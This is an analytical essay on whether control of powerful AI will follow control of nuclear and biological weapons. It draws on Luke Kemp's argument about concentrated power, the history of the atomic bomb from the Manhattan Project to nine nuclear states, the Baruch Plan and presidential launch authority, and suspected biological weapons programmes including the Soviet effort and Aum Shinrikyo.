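# Would the holders of nuclear and biological weapons also control powerful AI?

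## The claim that the holders of strategic weapons will also hold powerful AI

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Biological weapons, which are used to spread disease, are harder to count because states that keep them have strong reason to hide them. Both are strategic weapons, meaning they can kill on a scale that changes relations between states. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI. Some writers expect powerful AI to end up with the states and organisations that already hold weapons of mass destruction, or with an equally small group. Others expect it to spread as most software has, giving many people a share of both the benefits and the power.

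Who holds both matters because AI could change how much power a nuclear arsenal gives its holder. Nuclear deterrence depends on the near certainty that a state can still strike back after an attack. If AI let one country find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, that certainty would disappear, and the country could make demands that nobody dared refuse. In a November 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, argued that AI could make the nuclear world far more dangerous even if deterrence holds, by setting off arms races, encouraging riskier postures and leaving leaders very little time to respond.

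### Kemp's argument

Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), has made the broadest historical case that control of dangerous technologies is concentrated. In a 2021 BBC article, he asked who is causing the destruction of the planet and gave the same answer for nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies. CSER quotes his answer as "secretive, unchecked, power".

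The argument is that only organizations with large resources can endanger humanity. An individual cannot build a warhead, and one household's heating has almost no effect on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Armed forces and their suppliers, fossil fuel companies and the largest technology firms can do harm on a large scale. They have the money and legal protection to work on something dangerous for years, and they can keep what they learn about the risks secret. They also collect the profits, while everyone else shares the harm. On this account, it is a mistake to say that humanity endangers itself, because most people have no part in it.

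Kemp set the argument in a much longer history in *Goliath's Curse* (Penguin Random House, 2025). He calls a large society built on hierarchies a "Goliath" because it looks imposing but is fragile. Henry Wismayer's profile of Kemp in the magazine Noema, *Humanity's Endgame*, lists three "fuels" that Kemp thinks such societies need: resources that are easy to see, steal and store, such as grain; land that people cannot easily leave; and weapons that a few can monopolise. Anyone near a flint outcrop could make a flint point, but bronze weapons required scarce metal and trained smiths, so whoever controlled the supply could arm his own men and keep bronze from his rivals.

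All three fuels in Kemp's scheme have modern forms, and each involves AI. Data is now a resource to loot, alongside fossil fuels and fertiliser. Autonomous drones join thermonuclear warheads among the weapons that a few can monopolise. Mass surveillance prevents people from escaping. Kemp calls one possible future the "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. He complains that the people who build AI speculate publicly about its power to wipe out humanity while they lobby governments against regulation.

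In his account of how weapons spread, one belligerent city-state would frighten its neighbours into building hierarchies of their own, and an arms race followed. So a weapon can spread from one state to many and still be out of reach of nearly everyone who lives in them. A growing number of holders therefore doesn't prove that a technology has become widely available.

Kemp compiled a dataset of the lifespans of 300 states across five thousand years. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of the book, quotes his averages as 326 years for states in general and 155 for the largest. These figures measure how long states last, not who ends up with a new technology, so the step from bronze to AI is an analogy. It holds only if somebody can corner the supply of AI as rulers once cornered metal. The figures also count against the idea that concentrated power is permanent, since even the largest states tended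 to collapse.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on planetary dangers, the historian Michael Bess (2022) takes the view that Kemp attacks, or one close to it. Bess writes that dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change threaten humankind as a whole, and he wants all the world's peoples to work together to cut carbon emissions. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Bess asks who must solve the problem, while Kemp asks who made it. But Kemp's answer fits some dangers better than others. A very small number of people can order a nuclear launch, whereas fossil fuels are burned in a vast number of engines, boilers and power stations. Relatively few companies extract those fuels, but a great many people want to go on burning them. AI lies somewhere between, because few organisations build the leading models but a great many people use them.

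### Building a model and copying one

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date, and by extension the companies that build them. A model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next.

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Before training, the numbers are close to random. A training program gives the model a piece of text, compares its guess about what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text, and further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. All this takes compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips, often for months.

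The finished model is a file that can be copied like any other. Most frontier companies therefore keep it on machines they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them monitor how people use the model, refuse requests and cut customers off. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter such an open-weight model, for instance by training it further on their own material, and the developer cannot recall it.

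Compute is only part of what a country or a company needs to build powerful AI. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, told Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, that he had looked for AI's equivalents of coal, steel and oil in the industrial age. He settled on data, computing hardware, human talent and institutions, by which he means the organisations that turn the other three into something useful. Some of these are much easier to keep from others. A government can count chips and stop a shipment, but it has a harder time stopping a researcher from taking a method she knows to a new employer.

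### The case for spread

The technology commentator Nova Spivack presents a rival view in *The Technopolitical Age*, where he contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear capabilities were costly to acquire, while AI is software that people can copy, modify, leak or reinvent. Nuclear weapons led to a world of two superpowers, and he expects AI to lead to one with dozens to thousands of actors.

Spivack asserts more than he demonstrates, but a stronger case can be made. Knowledge spreads because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and because rivals learn a good deal from seeing that something can be done. Training also gets cheaper as chips do more work for the same money and better methods need fewer chips to reach the same ability. A model that only the richest company could train one year may be within a university's budget some years later. Theft or deliberate publication can eliminate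 that delay, since a copied set of weights works as well as the original, whereas a state that steals a warhead design still has to obtain the uranium.

The last part of the case is that the remedy for concentrated power, where a few people decide for many who cannot check or remove them, is to have as many capable holders of AI as possible. On this view, once many people have the technology, a company that treats its users badly loses them to a competitor, and outside researchers can examine models for faults that the developer missed or hid. If a government turns AI on its own citizens, some of them will have AI too.

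AI could become cheap and common and still leave the holders of the newest models with a decisive advantage, at least in contests. The abilities that spread are mostly those the newest models had a year or two earlier. That delay matters little to a doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan, since she only needs a model that is good enough. It may be disastrous for an army that has to stop a cyberattack, because the army needs to be ahead of the attacker.

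Mutual checking also requires defence to keep pace with attack. If a thousand groups could each make a pandemic virus and one released it, the other 999 could do little about it. Wide access to such technologies increases the danger instead of spreading power. This is probably the best reason that people who dislike concentrated power still sometimes accept it.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that the holders of strategic weapons will also hold powerful AI can mean three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

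The claim can mean that the same states will have both. Kirkus Reviews names Russia, China and the United States among Kemp's Goliath states, and all three have nuclear weapons. But big, rich states tend to have more of everything, including data centres and warheads, so this overlap would not show that having one leads to having the other. The informative cases are poor states with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, and rich states without them, such as Japan. If the rich states in this group get powerful AI and the poor ones do not, nuclear weapons have little to do with who controls it.

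The claim can also mean that the same ministries, contractors and executives will control both. Naomi Klein, the Canadian writer, comes close to this in an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), which studies the social effects of AI. She describes "a three-legged stool" made up of the technology industry, the fossil fuel industry and the state, including its police and military. In her account, gas companies were alarmed that solar power had become cheaper than gas and needed a new market, which the technology industry gave them. She says the state takes up the technology, the three support one another, and the public has no part in it. But Klein is describing partners, and a company that sells a model to an army can attach conditions. The United States government had much tighter control over the first atomic bombs, which it ordered, paid for and owned in the 1940s.

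The claim can also mean that different people will hold AI, but just as few of them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a version of this argument on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. She recalled that when the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, public discussion treated its young developer, OpenAI, as the main actor, and that she and her colleagues answered that "this version of AI doesn't exist without big tech". The new companies leading an industry may depend on older, larger ones. This version of the claim would be true even if the five companies controlling all frontier AI were based in countries without nuclear weapons.

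If an American company leads in AI, that supports the claim that states with nuclear weapons will also have powerful AI, but it doesn't show whether the Pentagon can make the company do anything. Readers who confuse the claim about states with the claim about the people who control the weapons usually treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

### Four questions about control

"Hold" and "control" can refer to at least four things: who builds a technology, who owns it, who can direct or forbid its use, and who gains from it. The answers are much the same for a nuclear warhead, since a state commissions it, owns it and decides whether to fire it, but they differ for most other technologies.

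A company that builds a frontier model and keeps it on its servers owns the weights, but it may have trained them in another firm's data centre. The company can refuse to serve a customer, and a government can forbid it to serve one. Once a company releases a model's weights openly, nobody can block its use in practice, though a user with ten thousand chips can still run far more copies than a user with one chip.

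Kemp offers a thought experiment that changes the answer to only one of the four questions. He imagines that before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in New Mexico in 1945, a jury of 100 Americans chosen by lot had to decide whether to go ahead. Germany was out of the war, Japan was close to surrender, and physicists on the project had raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Kemp told Wismayer that the jury would almost certainly have said no. That can't be checked, and a good deal would depend on how the experts described the odds. But the thought experiment separates the power to build from the power to forbid, because the same laboratories would have built the same bomb and the state would have owned it, while the jury would have decided whether to explode it. Kemp does not think citizen juries would be enough. He also wants corporations and states to pay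 for the social and environmental damage they cause, and a limit of $10 million on anyone's wealth, both of which bear on who gains.

Kemp concedes most on the question of who gains. He told Wismayer that vaccines, low infant mortality and literacy above 80 per cent are real achievements that largely began with the Industrial Revolution. He credits unions, public health movements and other campaigns with spreading much of the benefit, and he points to the miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo who dig cobalt for the electronics industry, often for less than a couple of dollars a day. So a technology owned by a few people can still benefit many, though the benefits may come late and may have to be fought for. A full account of a technology therefore covers both who benefited and who could have withheld the benefits.

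### The nine cases

Nine cases, five from history and four from 2026, allow a partial test of these ideas. Kemp's scheme should fit the atomic bomb best, because the bomb needs a scarce material, as bronze did. Biological weapons need no rare metal, so if they also stayed with a few holders, something else must have limited their spread. Aircraft carriers and armed drones differ hugely in price, so comparing them helps test whether money alone decides who adopts a weapon. Cryptography, the science of secret codes, is mathematics and software, so it is the older technology most like AI as Spivack describes it. Steam power and electricity are not weapons, but they changed most of the economy and show most clearly who gained and when.

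The cases from 2026 are more direct but less settled. One is a comparison of the holders of frontier AI with the nine nuclear-armed states. Another is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI developer, which bears on who can direct or forbid the use of a model. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI also let only users they chose access two models, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, or those models' most dangerous abilities. Open-weight models are the obvious place to look for counterevidence. AI could also free rulers from their dependence on other people, a possibility that goes beyond all nine cases and may have no historical precedent.

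Nine chosen cases can show what is possible but not how often it happens, as an example from Kemp's own field shows. At Jebel Sahaba in northern Sudan, archaeologists found a cemetery more than 13,000 years old in which at least 38 of 64 skeletons bore signs of violent death. A historian who knew only that site would think prehistory was very violent. In 2013 the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli surveyed almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 prehistoric sites and found Jebel Sahaba to be the only instance of mass conflict. Kemp uses their survey against scholars who, he says, build theories of collapse on a few "cherry-picked" and emotive cases.

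The same complaint applies to technologies. To estimate how often they stay with their first holders, a researcher would need a full list of important technologies, compiled without regard to how each turned out. But a single case can disprove a claim that governments always or never keep control of dangerous technologies. One that spread beyond the governments that tried to keep it would show that control can fail, and one that stayed with a few states for eighty years would show that control can last that long.

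## How the atomic bomb went from one state to nine

The atomic bomb began with scientists who feared that Germany would build one first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. The next year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a kilogram or so of the right kind of uranium would be enough. Their figure was far too low, but it made the bomb look practical. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the work, soon known as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the weapon at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

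By 1945 the scientists who had asked for the bomb had little say in what happened to it. In July, with Germany beaten, Szilard collected about 70 signatures for a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use it on Japan before offering detailed public terms of surrender. Groves delayed the petition, and Truman probably never read it.

Groves wanted the explosives maker DuPont to build the plutonium factories because it was used to building dangerous plants quickly. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, a short official history, the firm hesitated. Its experts thought regular production in 1945 was possible only if every assumption proved right, and they thought the odds were poor. Critics had called DuPont a merchant of death after the First World War, so it accepted a fee of one dollar. The contract gave the government all patent rights.

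DuPont insisted on running the plutonium project itself, but it remained free to leave. After the war it asked to stop running Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state. The Secretary of War pleaded with the company's president to stay on, but he politely declined. The government kept the reactors and the plutonium and brought in General Electric to run the site.

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) cites a once-secret personnel report showing that the project had 125,310 workers at its peak in mid-1944. Because turnover was high, he estimates that about half a million people worked on it during the war, or one American in 250. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 per cent of American spending on the war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant and payroll to those of the whole American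 car industry. Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand of these workers. Most of the others built and ran the factories at Hanford and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and few of them knew what the factories were for.

### Why the government could keep it

The factories were so large because the material was so hard to make. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive chain reaction that a bomb needs. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so Oak Ridge had to separate them by their roughly 1 per cent difference in weight, a little at a time, through a long series of machines. Hanford's reactors turned some uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that also works in a bomb, and operators behind thick shielding then extracted it from the radioactive fuel. Physicists call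 uranium-235 and plutonium fissile materials.

Bombs required fissile material, so whoever controlled the factories that made it controlled the bombs. A physicist who left Los Alamos could remember the design but couldn't use it without that material. A private company could not have built another plant the size of Hanford without the government noticing. The construction camp there had room for up to 51,000 people, according to the Department of Energy.

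Congress turned this practical advantage into a legal monopoly with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the United States and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The commission could lend some material to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for a weapon. It could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and only the president could direct it to hand them to the armed forces. Although the Act's statement of purpose includes "strengthening free competition in private enterprise", it abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

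The Act also covered "restricted data", which it defined as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material and on using it for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The definition applied wherever the data came from, so it could include something that a physicist had worked out alone at home. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes to set up a programme restricting the spread of information.

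Even so, secrecy was the weakest of these barriers. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb would work, which was the most valuable secret. Six days later, the US Army published a general technical account of how it had made one.

### How the monopoly ended

Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, largely because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. From 1944 the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's supply, above all from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Kemp describes Bronze Age rulers doing much the same with metal. The attempt failed because uranium is fairly common if a state will accept poor ore. The Soviet Union mined it in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, partly with forced labour, and tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

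Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without American secrets, which would mean espionage saved two or three years at most. It doesn't seem to have saved much labour, since Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project.

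Nearly every later programme drew on a state that was further ahead.

| State | First test | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | British and refugee scientists; ore from the Belgian Congo and Canada |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Spies in the Manhattan Project |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Its scientists' wartime work at Los Alamos |
| France | 1960 | Fairly little; some of its scientists had worked on the wartime project in Canada |
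| China | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, until 1960 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | A French reactor and plutonium plant |
| India | 1974 | A Canadian reactor, with American heavy water |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Enrichment designs taken from the Netherlands; Chinese help |
| North Korea | 2006 | Soviet training; enrichment technology from Pakistan |

*Exporting the Bomb* (2010), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, argues that states help others get nuclear weapons when doing so will cause more trouble for a rival than for themselves. China's help to Pakistan, for instance, was a problem mainly for India. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who took the enrichment designs from his job in the Netherlands, later ran the nearest thing to a private market in nuclear technology. His known customers were the governments of Iran, Libya and North Korea.

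### Why there are nine and not twenty-five

In March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that the nine had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States owned almost 86 per cent of them. China, whose arsenal is growing, had about 620.

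Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his numbers described what might happen if such efforts failed. He meant the warning to help prevent that outcome, so it can't be scored like an ordinary forecast. But he assumed that many countries able to build a bomb would do so, and most of them did not.

The usual explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without the bomb promise not to get one and to let inspectors check their civil nuclear plants. In return they get access to civil technology, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, and North Korea is the only one that joined without the bomb and later tested one. That record overstates the treaty's effect, because states that wanted the bomb could stay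 out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, and Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. The treaty probably helped most with countries that were willing to go without the bomb if their neighbours did, since inspections gave each of them some reason to trust the others.

The evidence for the effect of alliances is better, because some American allies started programmes and then stopped. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea into cancelling its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut down its programme after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist told American officials how far the work had got. Both governments depended on American protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. But Britain and France were also allies and built bombs, while Sweden, which had no formal protector, dropped its programme in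 the 1960s.

Cost only partly explains which states have the atomic bomb. Pakistan and North Korea were poor when they built theirs, while Germany and Japan could easily have paid for a bomb but have not built one. But cost and the difficulty of making fissile material help explain why only states have the bomb. No company, rebel army or terrorist group has produced enough fissile material for one.

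Another possible explanation is that few governments have wanted the bomb very much. Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that the leaders who choose it are an unusual kind of nationalist, who fear a rival and feel sure that their country can match it. This fits Sweden better than the alliance explanation does. Elsewhere the two explanations are hard to separate, because a country with a strong protector has less reason to want its own weapon. Together they explain most of the rich countries that could have built a bomb and didn't.

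Neither restraint is permanent. Tytti Erasto of SIPRI told the broadcaster DW in 2026 that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden had changed drastically since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and their entry into NATO. So far the change in Europe has mostly meant relying more on bombs that another country controls. Kristensen and Korda report that Britain will buy 12 American F-35A aircraft to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, in which allied aircraft would carry American bombs. An American president would still have to authorize their use.

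### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up the bomb while it was still the only country that had it. In March 1946 a State Department committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer did much to shape. It proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Inspectors would not have to judge whether each national plant was secretly making bombs, because only the authority could lawfully run such plants and any other plant would be evidence of cheating. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

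Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he proposed that the authority should control the world's uranium and thorium, own the output of all large fissile-material plants and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. No great power could use its UN veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working.

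The timing was a serious problem for the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory and hand over its nuclear industry while its rival still had bombs, and then trust that rival to disarm. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs before setting up any detailed controls. The veto was just as hard to settle, because the Soviet Union was usually outnumbered at the UN and had little else to protect it there. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates also privately called the clause "unrealistic". In December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

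Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The United States gave them reasons for doubt. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and on 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited sharing even industrial nuclear information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that safeguards worked.

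Later judgements differ on how sincere the offer was. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the early 1970s, calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from the years 1944 to 1951 for other dangerous technologies. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), concludes that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical". Both views can be right, since Oppenheimer could sincerely support a plan that other officials backed because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

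### Who can order a launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The rule began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the armed forces to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the president control over making the bombs and handing them to the military, and later presidents kept the decision to use them.

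A president may consult advisers but does not have to. An aide nearby carries a case with the attack options, and the president reads out a code to prove his identity. A military command centre then sends the order to the crews, who could launch land-based missiles within minutes. At several points in the chain, two people must act together, which guards against a rogue officer, but nobody has a legal veto over the president. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. AI has probably not changed this arrangement yet. Kristensen and Korda say that its main role in nuclear command is assumed to be support work such as maintenance and training, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

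The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that nuclear decisions had escaped democratic control altogether, and that Americans had in effect handed them to guardians, Plato's term for rulers who supposedly know best. He thought the hardest questions about nuclear strategy were moral, such as how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill for its own safety. He therefore rejected the defense that the subject is too technical for voters, since training in physics or strategy gives nobody a better claim to answer moral questions. But he did not think an uninformed public could take over either. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he proposed that about a thousand citizens, picked by lottery, should study a question for perhaps a year and then give their view. Unlike Kemp's Trinity jury, they would only advise.

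Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and that the US has to get rid of them. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and she reads the right to bear arms as a rule that spreads military power across the population. A government that wants a conventional war must persuade legislators to vote for it and a great many people to fight in it, but a president can start a nuclear war without persuading either group.

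Supporters of the present system answer that a missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Congress can't debate in that time, and an enemy might be tempted to attack if it knew retaliation required a vote. This is a good argument for sole authority when missiles are already in the air, but not for sole authority over a first strike, which a president might consider for days. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring a declaration of war before any first use, but Congress has not passed their bill.

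Another answer is that somebody has to decide, and an elected president is better than a general. Giving officers more room to refuse orders would move power to people nobody elected. They already have a little room to refuse. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly.

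Scarry's history is also open to challenge. The United States has fought large conventional wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq since Congress last declared war in 1942, so the bomb can't be the only reason Congress's check on war has weakened. But those wars still needed soldiers, and resistance to the draft made the war in Vietnam harder to continue. Building the bomb once took many people too, but most of the half million who worked on it had no chance to object because they didn't know what they were making.

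### What AI shares with the bomb

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present to the years between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, but much of it holds. Like the bomb, frontier AI depends on scarce equipment and on large sites that are hard to hide. Among the constraints on it, Ferguson lists advanced chip factories, the lithography machines they need, electricity, and elite engineers, who he says number in the hundreds. AI also takes far more money than the bomb did. Ferguson puts capital spending at up to $9 trillion over five years, whereas Wellerstein converts the cost of the Manhattan Project to about $30 billion in 2012 prices. Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, and a government that wanted to control AI would probably start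 with them.

The comparison with the bomb fails once somebody has trained a model, because a stolen copy of the weights is the finished product, whereas Fuchs passed on only a design. This is one reason a lead in AI may not last the four years that the American nuclear monopoly did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but nobody can yet reliably measure what a model can do, a problem that a Baruch Plan for AI would have to deal with.

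Ownership is also different. Congress could easily nationalise fissile material in 1946 because there was hardly any private nuclear industry to object. The leading AI models belong to companies with many millions of customers, and the same data centre can serve both an army and a hospital. Rendall and colleagues recount that an American commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI in 2024. Such a programme would have to absorb or hire an industry that already existed.

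The largest difference between the bomb and AI may be demand. There are nine nuclear powers rather than twenty-five largely because most governments could do without the bomb or rely on an ally's. A bomb is useful mainly as a threat, whereas AI can write software, read scans and run an office, so almost every government and company has a reason to want it.

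## Why biological weapons stayed rare while the knowledge spread

A government can make biological weapons without a scarce material like plutonium. The bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil in much of the world, vaccine factories use a lot of the same equipment as weapons plants, and scientists have published research on dangerous diseases for well over a century. Yet as far as anyone can tell from public evidence, biological weapons haven't spread much further than nuclear weapons, which suggests that scarce material isn't the only thing keeping weapons of mass destruction in a few hands.

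The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It covers germs and toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The convention had 186 members at the end of 2024, according to the State Department (2025). All the nuclear-armed states except Israel have joined.

Most nuclear-armed states want their rivals to know about their weapons, since a secret weapon can't deter anyone. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that has biological weapons is violating the treaty, so it denies having them. As a result, there is no list of acknowledged holders of biological weapons comparable to the list of nine nuclear-armed states.

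### Suspected programmes

In its April 2025 report, the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It expressed concern about China and Iran but did not claim that either has one now. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to exchange information about their biological research each year, but the promise is not legally binding and many do not keep it.

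| State | American finding | What the state has declared |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Offensive programme, inherited from the Soviet Union and developed since | "Nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research |
| North Korea | Offensive programme, with some capability since at least the 1960s | Nothing to report in 1990, and no declaration since |
| China | Programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s; concern about recent toxin research | A declaration every year since 1989, but never a past programme |
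| Iran | Still intends to do offensive research | Two incomplete declarations since 2011; earlier ones mentioned only defensive studies |

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that North Korea keeps biological and chemical weapons for use in a war or an unconventional attack, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday (2026).

The accused governments deny having biological weapons programmes. Russia says it has none, and in 2022 it accused the United States of running one in Ukraine. The UN Security Council declined to open the investigation Russia wanted. When an American researcher suggested in 2015 that a North Korean pesticide plant could make anthrax, North Korea invited the whole US Congress to visit the plant.

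Outsiders can't check much of this because the State Department publishes its conclusions but keeps most of its evidence secret. It does point to building work at a Russian military institute that once turned viruses into weapons, but a defensive laboratory might need the same renovation. The department's list of suspects also changes. According to the Arms Control Association, its report covering 2002 and 2003 named Cuba and Syria as well as the four countries above. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. That claim came largely from one informant, who later admitted lying, and nobody found the factories.

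The convention has no inspectors who could settle such disputes. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. The case against Russia is probably the strongest, because the Soviet programme certainly existed and Russia has never opened its military laboratories to outsiders.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat ran dozens of institutes and factories, the military ran older laboratories, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

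Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the Soviet programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. A large state had broken the treaty for nearly twenty years without being caught, which is another reason to be careful about calling biological weapons rare.

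Even with all those people, moving a weapon's production from one site to another was hard. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, describes the Soviet anthrax weapon in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. An institute in Russia designed it and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make it until a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to local conditions and equipment. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

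The Soviet Union never used Biopreparat's weapons in a war, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with thousands of members and a great deal of money. It recruited science graduates, and Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, ran its biological work. In the early 1990s the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. At least some of its anthrax was a strain that vets use as a vaccine and that does not cause the disease in people.

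The cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme by a non-state group discovered so far, according to Bleek in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of both programmes that drew on insiders' accounts (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 2012). He thought a trained chemist could follow a recipe, but that in biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

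Bleek also found that repeated failure did not deter the Aum cult. It stopped because the police raided it after the subway attack, and it is hard to know what its members would have learned with a few more years of practice.

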